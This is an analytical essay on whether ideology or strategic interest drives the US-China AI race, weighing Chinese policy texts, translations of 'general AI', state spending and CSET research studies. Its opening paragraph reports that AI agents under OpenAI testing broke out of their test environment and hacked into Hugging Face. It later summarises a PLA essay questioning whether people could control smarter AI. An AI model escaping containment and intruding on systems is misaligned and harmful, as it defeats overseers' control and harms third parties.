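# Ideology or self-interest: what drives the US-China AI race, and what that means for slowing development

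## What is being asked, and what each answer would predict

The United States and China have the two most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) industries in the world, and politicians in Washington commonly describe them as being in a race. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and calls for a slowdown followed. House Speaker Mike Johnson responded in September that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China", according to TechCentral.ie's *AI looms large ahead of next week's Xi, Trump summit in Washington*. By then, worries about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the summit between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

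Whether either government would slow down if shown that racing is dangerous depends on why it is racing. A government driven by fixed beliefs about its rival, its own destiny or the technology will probably not change course when it hears about the risks. But if it is racing because it expects to end up safer or stronger, it has a reason to stop once it expects the opposite, at least if the other side stops too.

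### Terms and actors

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but definitions vary in ways that affect the argument. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets the bar at the level of the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. According to The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025), the most common formulation adds that AGI would create crucial strategic advantages for whoever reaches it first. Anyone who accepts that wording has already accepted much of the case for racing. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former Obama adviser, says one could argue that a form of AGI already exists, and he expects no clear moment of arrival.

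Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, but since September 2026 the Trump administration has used the abbreviation "SI" for AI in general. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said that Americans invented SI and that it is already spreading prosperity (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026), referring to products on the market.

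In a race, each party speeds up because it wants to reach a capability before the others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as saying that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win". The competitors also have to want the same thing. Pascal and Hwang (2019) complained in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* that nobody had said what the countries were racing toward, and people still give different answers. For David Sacks, who was Trump's AI czar, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That is a contest for market share, which someone can want to win without caring much who builds AGI first.

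Restraint means choosing to develop more slowly, or not to develop something, when one could do otherwise. Some of what looks like Chinese restraint does not fit this definition. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, says that American export controls on chips make it harder for Chinese laboratories to train large models. If a laboratory trains a smaller model because it cannot buy the chips, that does not show whether it would hold back if it had them.

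Neither country is a single actor. In China, a small group at the top of the Communist Party sets the direction, the State Council (the cabinet) issues national plans, ministries carry them out, and companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot build the models. In the United States, the White House controls chip exports and negotiates with Beijing, while Congress, where Democrats won both houses in the 2026 midterms, writes the laws. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta build most of the leading models. These actors often disagree. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to slow the pace while Trump wanted AI "exactly where it is", according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian advises anyone asking how seriously China takes AGI to first define each word in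 the question.

### Three beliefs that share the name of ideology

People who blame ideology for the race may have any of three beliefs in mind.

One possible motive is belief in one's own political system. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both say a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states do. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) found that advocates of the race present a choice between American AI with democratic values and a Chinese alternative under state control. Laboratory results don't bear directly on this kind of belief, but it need not prevent restraint. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* points out that the United States and the Soviet Union had opposed systems but shared an interest in avoiding accidental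 nuclear war.

Another is the belief that AGI is near and decisive. Transformer divides it into three claims that became popular in Washington after the release of ChatGPT: AGI will come soon, it will come suddenly, and whoever has it first will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a phrase from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the Lowy Institute, a superintelligent system might provide such an advantage by crippling the adversary's military command through cyberattacks, or by improving itself until no rival could catch up with its owner's science. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that, for people who hold the whole belief, going as fast as possible while denying China chips becomes "the only rational play". Chan sees an "almost sort of ideological focus on AGI" in the United States. He says the Chinese are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled",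 meaning that they take AI very seriously as something to spread through the economy but mostly do not organise their efforts around AGI.

The remaining belief is that the rival is racing. At a hearing cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a House Republican said, "We are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence", and senators of both parties have said similar things. This is a disputed factual claim. Rendall and colleagues see no obvious sign, "at any rate in public", that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Beijing has its own version of the belief, about American intentions. Jonathan Czin of Brookings told TechCentral.ie of "a deeply ingrained suspicion" there that any dialogue on restraint is a trap to slow China down.

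Believing that AGI is near and supporting an AI race don't always go together. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction while serving an administration that wants to beat China. Rendall and colleagues think AGI may well come soon and conclude that nobody should race for it.

A belief can also be false without being ideological. Under the ideological explanation, a state races because of beliefs that do not change with costs and risks. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is racing, but would slow down if it learned otherwise, is pursuing its interests with bad information. Whether a belief counts as ideological here depends on whether the government would revise it given contrary evidence, not on its content.

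### Strategic and commercial interest

The rival explanation is that states race out of strategic self-interest, because they expect racing to make them safer or stronger. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, take this view of both countries and credit each with "logical geopolitical and economic objectives". Self-interest does not by itself favour slowing down. The Brussels Times argues that China has good reasons to refuse a slowdown: its models are closing the gap, it is adding electricity supply much faster than the United States, and a slowdown now would cap development just as those advantages begin to matter. But no state gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligent system, as Rendall and colleagues stress, so even a purely selfish government has some reason to want its competitors to be careful.

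Commercial interest is what companies gain from a race, and it may differ from the state's interest. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it brings them government patronage. But commercial interest can also favor a slowdown. According to the Center for American Progress, Anthropic said in 2026 that the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the industry's pace. The Brussels Times accepts that the safety concerns are real, but adds that a slowdown that also bound China would freeze the race while American companies still lead. A company's support for slowing down is therefore weak evidence that it has set profit aside.

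### What would tell the explanations apart

The table takes each explanation in its pure form, as if nothing else moved the actor.

| Explanation | Official texts | Spending | Reaction to evidence of danger | Reaction to a rival's offer of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in one's political system | Present a contest of systems, in private as well as in public | Continues even where returns are poor | Little change; danger becomes a reason for the right side to get there first | Refusal, or acceptance only with a guaranteed lead |
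| Belief that AGI is near and decisive | Name AGI as a goal, with dates | Goes to the largest training runs, at the expense of other uses | Faith in solving the problem on the way | Deep suspicion, since a little cheating could decide everything |
| Belief that the rival is racing | Cite the rival's plans as the reason to hurry | Follows reports of the rival's spending | Concern, but no slowdown while the rival continues | Treats the offer as a trick, even when it could check compliance |
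| Strategic self-interest | Weigh costs and benefits; wording changes with circumstances | Follows expected gains in security and growth | Slows if the danger outweighs the gain and others will slow too | Accepts if it can check compliance and survive being cheated |
| Commercial interest | Company submissions invoke the rival when asking for subsidies or lighter rules | Follows revenue and investors | Supports rules that spare its own products | Welcomes an offer that protects a lead, opposes one that costs sales |

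A government driven by self-interest and one driven by ideology may both write about national strength and buy chips, so a government's texts and spending do little to show which explanation is right. Its reactions are better evidence, but they are rarer and have their own complications.

Evidence that AI is dangerous is often also evidence that it is powerful. Agents that can break into a company unasked could presumably do so on orders, so a self-interested government might conclude from such an incident that it needs the technology sooner. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who fears a similar reaction from Beijing if it comes to believe in AGI late and has to pay more to catch up. People who already favour racing can also use the danger as an argument for it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024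 that the United States should stay well ahead partly so that it could spend some of its lead on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed both that Washington would want to spend its lead that way and that China would not attack first.

A refused offer is also hard to interpret, because the offer may have been a poor one. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, he also proposed tighter export controls so that democracies would keep as large a lead as possible. China's foreign ministry dismissed the proposal as fearmongering. An ideological government would have done that, but so would a self-interested one that thought it was being asked to accept second place.

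### Why the explanations overlap

Ideology can determine how bad officials think losing would be, and they then pursue their self-interest on that basis. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red", which treated defeat by the adversary as worse than risking nuclear war. They suggest that officials in an AI race might reason the same way and tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

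Two governments could both put the chance of catastrophe from racing at one in ten and still choose differently. One that sees second place as a lost export market would stop, while one that sees it as the end of free government would carry on. Both have calculated, but they differ in how much they fear losing, which formal models represent as a payoff. Changing the second government's decision would require raising its estimate of the danger a long way or persuading it that losing would be less terrible than it thinks.

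Interests also shape beliefs. Rendall and colleagues think that some promoters of the race probably believe their own story, while others may inflate the threat. Edelman goes further about the United States, where he thinks people mostly use "race" to justify policies they have already chosen. He thinks the idea is more deeply built into politics and economics in China. This seems to conflict with Chan's description, in the same conversation, of American obsession and Chinese pragmatism. They may have had different races in mind, since Chan was speaking of AGI and Edelman of economic and political competition more broadly.

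### What outsiders can learn about motive

Official texts may be propaganda. In late September 2026, *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, a commentary in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, argued for competition and cooperation without permanent confrontation. Earlier that month, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had called AI "the main battleground" of global competition. Beijing could easily publish an English-language article like this whether or not it is racing, and a security minister has his own reasons to stress rivalry. Even an undisputed text can be read in opposite ways. Transformer points out that China's "AI+" plan of August 2025 does not mention AGI, while the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* treats the same plan as evidence for the claim in its title.

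Spending is harder to fake, but it has several motives at once. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that the four largest American cloud companies announced about $650 billion of AI spending in a single year, while Chinese companies concentrated on efficiency, adoption and robotics. Brookings attributes the Chinese pattern partly to Beijing's policy and partly to industry constraints, so low spending on AGI doesn't necessarily mean low interest in it.

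Trade decisions have the same problem. Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the American government has not consistently raced. Sacks, who prefers Chinese AI to run on American chips, could count the sale as a move in the race, and Nvidia makes money from it either way. A costly signal, meaning an act that would harm anyone who did it without the intent behind it, would be stronger evidence. For example, a government that let foreign inspectors into its data centres would give up secrets it would want to keep if it planned to cheat.

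Outsiders would most like to know how leaders argue in private, but they cannot find this out about leaders in Beijing. Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, relays a second-hand account from a Chinese university expert that AGI is not driving Party policy. Chinese company leaders may not know much more. According to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, company leaders at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 said they had felt no government pressure to stop releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, even as press reports said Beijing was considering export limits on advanced ones.

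American officials' private views leak more often than those of Chinese leaders. Joe Biden's senior aides told reporters privately that they calculated every move to keep China from winning the AI race, and nothing comparable has come out of the Chinese Communist Party's leadership. People comparing the two countries therefore tend to set private American remarks against public Chinese ones, which may explain some of the difference in tone.

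## What Chinese leaders and plans say about general AI

Chinese leaders seldom discuss AGI in public, so the dispute over whether they want it rests on a few official documents and the meaning of one term in them, 通用人工智能. In this term, 人工智能 means "artificial intelligence" and 通用 means "general" or "general-purpose". The term can therefore refer to AGI or simply to AI that does more than one job, such as existing chatbots that can draft letters and translate menus. Heide notes in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that the English may be "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on the context.

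### One line from 2017, translated three ways

The State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. It called AI "a new focus of international competition", said the major developed countries were making AI a national strategy, and wanted China to build a first-mover advantage. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan aimed to make China the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan's objectives include deadlines for industry size, legislation and scientific standing, but none for human-level AI.

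The disputed term, 通用人工智能, appears in a box of research topics where the State Council listed eight fields of basic theory. The entry for the first field, "big data intelligence", includes the phrase 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论, which DigiChina translates as "data-driven common AI data models and theories". For the term DigiChina renders as "common AI", the Jamestown Foundation uses "general artificial intelligence", and *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan 2026) uses "AGI".

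Under the first translation, the research topic is mathematics that many kinds of AI could share, whereas under Chan's, China's cabinet put human-level AI on its research agenda five years before ChatGPT. The rest of the entry, which covers natural-language understanding and decisions made with incomplete information, fits either translation. Even Chan, whose wording is the most ambitious of the three, concludes that Beijing is not focused on AGI, because he sees only one passing mention of it. Under any of the translations, one item in a long list of research topics is weak evidence of a national goal.

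Elsewhere, the State Council's plan refers more plainly to human-level ability. It calls for "blended" systems of people and machines whose learning and reflection would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". But these systems include people, so this is also some way from AGI.

### What the leadership has added since

In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, the Politburo (the Party's top leadership, then 24 people) promoted general AI (通用人工智能) for the first time in the published summary of a meeting. In a single sentence, it asked officials to attach importance to developing general AI, build an ecosystem for innovation, and attach importance to preventing risks. The sentence does not define the term, set a deadline or mention a rival.

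State newspapers have defined general AI. In early 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk staged a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic on whether China is racing to AGI. The Skeptic cites an article in People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, that distinguishes general AI from AI built for one task, and infers that the leaders meant something fairly ordinary. But the passage, which Chan quotes, also calls general AI "strong AI" and says that such systems can draw inferences the way people do. Its example is still close to the chatbots that companies were then building: a system that takes in text, images and speech and applies what it has learned to a new task. Economic Daily, another state newspaper, defined the term by "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", according to Heide. Both definitions go beyond software with several functions, but neither includes superintelligence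 or a lead that no rival could overcome.

The bureaucracy seems to have interpreted "general AI" modestly. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology made it a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The Skeptic adds that the projects aimed at data centres with just 1,024 AI chips.

Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025. He called AI a strategic technology that would lead a new round of scientific and industrial change, and he asked for chips and basic software under China's own control. He did not mention AGI, according to Chan, although the Politburo had used the term two years earlier and DeepSeek had released its R1 model only months before.

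Xi also told the Politburo to 占领先机、赢得优势. Jamestown translates this as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" and interprets the session as a tacit endorsement of AGI. But 先机 means an early opportunity, and the Chinese phrase contains no word for "decisive". The translation could lead readers who know Bostrom's phrase "decisive strategic advantage" to attribute to Xi a theory he did not state.

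In August 2025 the State Council published its opinions on "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through the economy. The full English text is *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The State Council wants the penetration rate of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Its examples of smart devices include phones, computers, connected cars, robots and wearables, so phones alone could presumably account for much of the target. The section on models supports research along several technical paths, new model architectures and more efficient training, but does not name general AI. The State Council also wants breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which would be useful both for training frontier models and for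 serving many users.

The name AI Plus recalls "Internet Plus", a 2015 policy in which AI was only the eleventh sub-item, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs. Chan thinks the resemblance shows how Beijing understands AI. He points out that nobody won the internet, and that the question was who could make the most use of it over the long run.

General AI reappeared in March 2026 in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets priorities up to 2030. The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* quotes the Chinese text, which encourages several kinds of AI research and then adds 探索通用人工智能发展路径, or "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. But the 2017 plan also uses the term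 通用人工智能, in a box of research topics, so the claim is true only if the term meant something else in 2017 or if the box doesn't count.

Specialists who wrote about the plan for DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) disagree about how to translate the same words. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society reads them as "artificial general intelligence", though he was one of the four translators who wrote "common AI" in 2017. He may have changed his mind, or the term may have come to mean more since then, as Chinese company founders began to use "AGI" openly. Johanna Costigan, a writer who co-edited the forum, translates the words as "general-purpose AI" and thinks "general" refers to what the tool is used for. She also points out that the 2026 Government Work Report, which covers a single year, does not mention AGI. To her, this suggests that the goal is some years off.

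Even a short phrase in a five-year plan may have consequences. An anonymous commenter on the forum post argues that these plans usually influence the criteria for promoting provincial leaders, so this line will commit resources in a way that the 2017 document did not. Provincial budgets and targets can confirm or refute that prediction.

### Two readings of the same documents

Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in The Wire China in 2025 that Chinese policy aims at adoption and development. They report that most influential policy advisers in China see the current kind of AI as a promising step toward AGI, but probably not enough to reach it. To judge what the leaders want, they use a broader document, the 2024 Resolution on reform and modernisation, which Xi helped to draft. It focuses on China's social and economic goals and its dependence on foreign technology.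 They find no sign of a project like the Manhattan Project. ChinaTalk also sides with the Skeptic in its debate, finding no clear evidence that senior policymakers expect AGI soon.

The documents cited in the Jamestown analysis do not support its claim that the AI Plus opinions "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark". The analysis does reasonably point out that adoption and frontier research need not compete. A government could want both, since widespread use brings revenue and political support, and breakthroughs bring independence from foreign suppliers. An adoption target of 90 percent therefore does not rule out an interest in AGI.

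Jamestown describes the State Council as urging firms to become "AI-native enterprises" with operating logics "rooted in general intelligence", but CSET translates the latter phrase as "based on AI", without "general". Jamestown also cites a June 2025 meeting at which the industry ministry ordered units to coordinate 通用大模型 (general large models) and 行业专用大模型 (industry-specific large models). The contrast makes it fairly clear that 通用 here means "not specific to one industry". Jamestown nevertheless treats the meeting as a sign that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy.

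The analysis also emphasizes a phrase in the 2017 plan about AI with "strong generalization capabilities". In machine learning, a system generalises well if it performs well on data it was not trained on, which even a program that only sorts X-rays can do. The analysis quotes 通用人工智能 from the 2017 plan but later says that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term.

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET reach a similar conclusion from different evidence, telling Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat that "both sides are talking the same endgame". They said the researcher Pei Wang proposed 通用人工智能 as a name for the concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularising in English as AGI. Their team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and finds the two terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

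This is good evidence of where the term came from and how Chinese writers on AI use it, and a reason not to assume the harmless meaning. It is less helpful for interpreting a Politburo summary or a five-year plan, which lack the brackets. Officials can borrow a researcher's term and mean less by it, as the ministry that grouped it with the metaverse apparently did. Chan found that a 2023 Beijing city government document on promoting general AI used the term almost interchangeably with "AI".

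Some passages also count against the sceptics. One is the mention of "strong AI" in People's Daily. ChinaTalk's Believer cites another, from an article that Gao Wen, a laboratory head who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote for the same newspaper in February 2025. Gao described a transition from weak to strong AI and called AI the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". The AI Plus opinions cover phones and wearables, but they open with revolutionary leaps in the productive forces and changes in the relations of production. In Marxist vocabulary that is a large claim, and it goes beyond Chan's comparison with electricity. Arcesati, in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, suggests that Beijing regards AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology. Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh, also writing before the new five-year plan, said that China's leaders had yet to make AGI a national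 priority or target. That is probably still true, since the plan's instruction to explore paths toward it is weaker than a target.

ChinaTalk's two speakers also disagree about a remark by Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who leads the Central Science and Technology Commission. Ding said that China "will not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". The Skeptic sees no race mentality in this remark. The Believer answers that it is diplomatic language meant to avoid alarming American policymakers further.

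Comparing Ding's remark with what Chinese leaders tell their own officials is one test of the Believer's reply, and the leaders' tone with officials is harsher. Xi asked the Politburo to win the advantage. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI in the new five-year plan, up from six in the last one, and quotes phrases such as "fierce international competition." So Ding's remark probably understates how competitive Chinese leaders feel. But he rejected only *unrestrained* competition, which is compatible with competing hard, and the harsher domestic texts still set no AGI target. As an example from practice, the Skeptic notes that Baidu had a demonstration version of its chatbot in March 2023 but waited months for regulators before opening it to the general public.

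The Believer's argument also weakens other evidence on the same side. If official denials of a race are a cover, it is hard to treat six characters in an official plan as an admission of one. Chan makes the related point that a government trying to hide an interest in AGI would probably stop local authorities and company founders from talking about it so freely, and Beijing has not.

### Counting directives instead of reading them

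All of this depends on a few passages that analysts picked out. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026) instead analyzes Chinese policy statistically, including AI policy from 1980 to 2024. It compares pairs of earlier and later directives to determine whether both govern the same policy area and, if so, whether the later one continues, expands, restricts or reverses the earlier one.

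Experts first labelled 1,000 pairs by hand. Chang and colleagues used these to train an open-weight language model and test it on pairs it had not seen. No document had extracts in both the training and test sets. The model then classified the AI-related pairs. For the years under Xi, it found 1,147 expansions, 86 restrictions and 18 outright reversals. For those under his predecessor, Hu Jintao, it found 36 expansions and 10 restrictions.

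To check for errors, a second expert relabelled 119 of the pairs without seeing the first labels, and the two coders agreed in 75.6 percent of cases. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.527, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The trained model reached 0.524 against the expert labels, so it did about as well as a person. However, in the 20 cases where both coders thought that a later directive continued, expanded or restricted the earlier one, they agreed on which of the three only seven times. An audit of another 158 pairs led the team to change 60 labels to "irrelevant", and retraining on the corrected labels barely changed the model's score. In a spot check of ten results from newer documents, eight were correct. Coding error alone probably could not reverse a ratio of 13 to 1, but the exact ratio deserves little weight.

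The bigger problem is how Chang and colleagues define their categories. They count a directive as an expansion if it broadens coverage, reach, resources, obligations or stringency, so the category includes both a new subsidy for AI companies and a new rule that they must pass a security review. A directive that relaxes such a rule may count as a restriction. The figures therefore don't show that promotion is winning over control. Chang and colleagues conclude that Chinese AI policy has not followed the steady tightening that Western media often portray. They may be right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from these counts, because tighter rules are among the expansions. The counts support a narrower conclusion, that the Chinese state has kept adding to its AI policy, whether to promote AI or to control it.

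The study is more useful for showing where policy changes. Only 1.6 percent of provincial pairs showed a change of direction, compared with 9.7 percent of national ones, since provinces mostly continue and carry out existing policy. Anhui and Beijing were exceptions, at 15.5 and 8.4 percent. Both had general-AI programmes by 2023, and Jamestown cites them as evidence that the goal was moving up toward national policy. But they may instead be unusually active places, in which case their experiments are weak evidence about the rest of the country.

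### What the wording leaves open

China's central documents set target dates for AI adoption and industry size, but in 2026 they call for exploring paths toward general AI without a deadline. That counts against the idea that Beijing believes AGI is near and decisive, at least as a public position. The government seems instead to have adjusted its use of the term in response to events. The Politburo adopted it after ChatGPT was released. Xi and the State Council left it out in 2025, and planners then brought it back in a hedged form.

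Self-interest is harder to separate from the belief that a rival is racing. The 2017 plan cited what developed countries were doing as part of its justification. When the five-year plan called for "extraordinary measures" to reduce reliance on foreign technology, an article in Study Times, the journal of the Central Party School, defended them by pointing to American and European chip legislation, according to Trivium. A government might cite its rivals because it is convinced that they are racing, or because doing so is an easy way to win support for spending. The 2017 plan also contains phrases about the socialist system and national rejuvenation, but these do not show that ideology is driving AI policy. Chang and colleagues note that Chinese directives on unrelated subjects can share the same formulaic language.

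The State Council wrote in 2017 that China should develop AI vigorously while minimising its dangers, and the Politburo put general AI and risk prevention in the same sentence in 2023. Neither body said in these passages which goal officials should put first if the two conflict, and that is the most important gap for judging the prospects of a slowdown.

We also can't learn much about the military from public plans. In January 2025 the armed forces' newspaper, PLA Daily, published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), an essay by two scholars at China's National Defense University. One of them, a former major general, designed the army's first large-scale computer wargaming system. They wrote 通用人工智能 once and then used the English acronym, which an editor's note defined as intelligence on a par with that of humans. They argued that AGI could make striking first the best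 defence, asked whether people could control something more intelligent than themselves, and urged readers to prepare for an adversary's surprise attack with AGI. So at least some people close to China's senior commanders have considered AGI in the American sense, including its dangers.

The essay is one contribution to a newspaper's discussion pages, and its English translator saw no follow-up in later military writing, which turned to practical uses of AI. The translator also notes that when Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a state drive toward AGI, he admitted that he had no view into China's defence sector. A classified programme could exist without appearing in any of these documents. Chan addresses that possibility mainly by looking at how China behaves. If Beijing were racing to build AGI, he would expect it to import as many advanced Nvidia chips as it could,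 take control of the big companies' data centres and stop those companies from giving their best models away.

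## What the Chinese state funds, builds and restricts

Beijing is planning state data centres alongside those of the big companies. It does not seem to be taking over the companies' own data centres, a step Chan counted as one sign of a race. In June 2026, government agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of computing hubs, according to Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*. State telecoms companies would run most of the hubs. The total excludes spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, and it is unclear how their data centres would fit in. If joining the network gave officials a say over private computing capacity, the plan would look more like a takeover. The plan was still at an early stage, and *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push*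 (Avcioglu, 2026) noted that Beijing had not confirmed it.

### Public money and what it buys

Bloomberg compares the $295 billion with the $725 billion that large American companies are setting aside for AI in 2026 alone. China's spending would average about $59 billion a year over the five years, or about a twelfth of the American figure.

In September 2026 China's industry ministry set a target of 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030, up from 2,180 in June 2026, according to Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026). An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. The ministry expects 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure between 2026 and 2030. This figure covers communications networks as well as data centres, and probably includes company money.

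China has had a state fund for chips, known as the "Big Fund", since 2014. The finance ministry, state companies and state banks have put 686.7 billion yuan into it in three rounds, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China backs chipmakers as 'one team,' while Korean firms go it alone*. Enikos' *Σι Τζινπίνγκ* cites economists' estimates, reported by the New York Times, that state-guided investment funds also put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

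| Money | Period | Total | Average per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft plan for state data centres | Five years | $295 billion | $59 billion | Bloomberg |
| Chinese information infrastructure | 2026–2030 | about $560 billion | $112 billion | Exame |
| Chinese chip "Big Fund" | 2014–2026 | about $100 billion | $8 billion | Korea JoongAng Daily |
| Chinese state-guided funds' investment in AI companies | 2000–2023 | $184 billion | $8 billion | Enikos |
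| Large American companies' AI spending | 2026 | $725 billion | $725 billion | Bloomberg |
| Private funding for AI in the United States | 2025 | $285 billion | $285 billion | Enikos |

The averages are simple divisions, with yuan converted at the rate in Bloomberg's report. The Chinese rows probably overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. They are also mostly public money, while the American rows are private because companies pay for most of the American build-out. Counting Chinese companies' own spending would narrow the gap, as would adjusting for China's lower costs for labour, components and construction. Even so, the Chinese state is not spending on the scale that American companies think they need to reach the frontier.

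The money also funds more than large models. A September 2026 plan for the electronics industry covers chips, satellite navigation, solar cells, humanoid robots and smart glasses, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Planul pe 5 ani al Chinei privind AI și cipurile*. Officials want the data-centre network to support AI in health care, transport and city management. Enikos links the interest in robots to China's shrinking and ageing population. In Yeni Şafak's *Çin'de yapay zeka endüstrisi 180 milyar doları aştı*, a Chinese official promised to prepare for brain-inspired AI and for "world models", which learn to predict how their surroundings behave. He was also pleased that more than 30 percent of large manufacturers now use AI.

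All this looks like broad industrial policy. A crash programme to build AGI would presumably have fewer sites and fewer purposes, and would put less effort into consumer products such as smart glasses. However, the government also wants clusters of up to 100,000 AI chips for the most ambitious projects, which would fit such a programme. Very few companies anywhere have built clusters that large. The obvious use for one is training a frontier model, but it could also serve ordinary users. Such clusters would therefore not prove that China had an AGI programme, though they would give it the option of a large training effort later.

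The state's patience with losses is another clue to its motives. The memory-chip maker CXMT lost 21 billion yuan between 2023 and 2025 while spending 185 billion on research and equipment. The city of Hefei had financed about 80 percent of its first project. CXMT had become the world's fourth-largest maker of its type of memory by 2025, so Hefei's investment looks commercial rather than ideological, though with a longer horizon than most private investors would accept.

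Some of the newer funds are reactions to American policy. Chinese chip companies set up a 3.91 billion yuan fund as American export controls tightened (Cao, 2026, *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund*). A month later, the state insurer China Life was preparing a $737 million fund (Feng, 2026, *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation*).

### CSET's search for AGI research

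The best evidence that the Chinese state pays for work on AGI comes from two studies by CSET. For one of them, *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023), William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and two colleagues listed a dozen research areas, such as reasoning, memory, planning, robotics and brain-like chips, that might help AI get past its existing limits. They searched Chinese and English databases for papers in each area by scientists affiliated with Chinese institutions. An expert helped pick out the most interesting papers, and the team used those papers' authors to find more. After further searches and several rounds of cuts, they had 850 papers, almost all from 2018 to 2022.

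The collection included papers in all twelve areas and 61 more on AGI in general. It also included work from 17 of the 20 Chinese organisations that CSET had already identified as pursuing AGI, based on their public statements. CSET concluded that China's claims to be working toward AGI "are genuine and must be taken seriously".

That conclusion is reasonable if "China" means a large number of Chinese scientists. It is less well supported as a claim about the state's priorities, because CSET deliberately left out thousands of papers on routine uses such as self-driving cars and facial recognition. This also means the 850 papers cannot show what share of Chinese research aims at AGI. CSET acknowledges that outsiders could not reproduce its selection, which depended on expert opinion. When choosing which authors to follow up, the team also gave papers an extra point for national funding, so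 the collection may lean toward state-funded work.

The research areas are broad too. Computer vision and robotics count as steps toward AGI, but people anywhere might work on either without caring about AGI. American papers would surely also have filled all twelve categories, but CSET did not run the same search on them. It also did not focus on large language models, the approach behind ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

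CSET's finding that the work is concentrated in Beijing is probably right but overstated. CSET credits five institutions with 587 papers, or 70 percent of the collection, but it added up their separate totals, so a paper with authors at two of them counts twice. Such overlap is likely because some senior scientists hold posts at more than one of the five.

CSET goes further in a one-page summary of the study, writing that China is moving toward broadly capable AI "as a matter of state policy". The papers can't establish that. The claim depends partly on the 2017 plan, where CSET reads 通用人工智能 in the ambitious sense.

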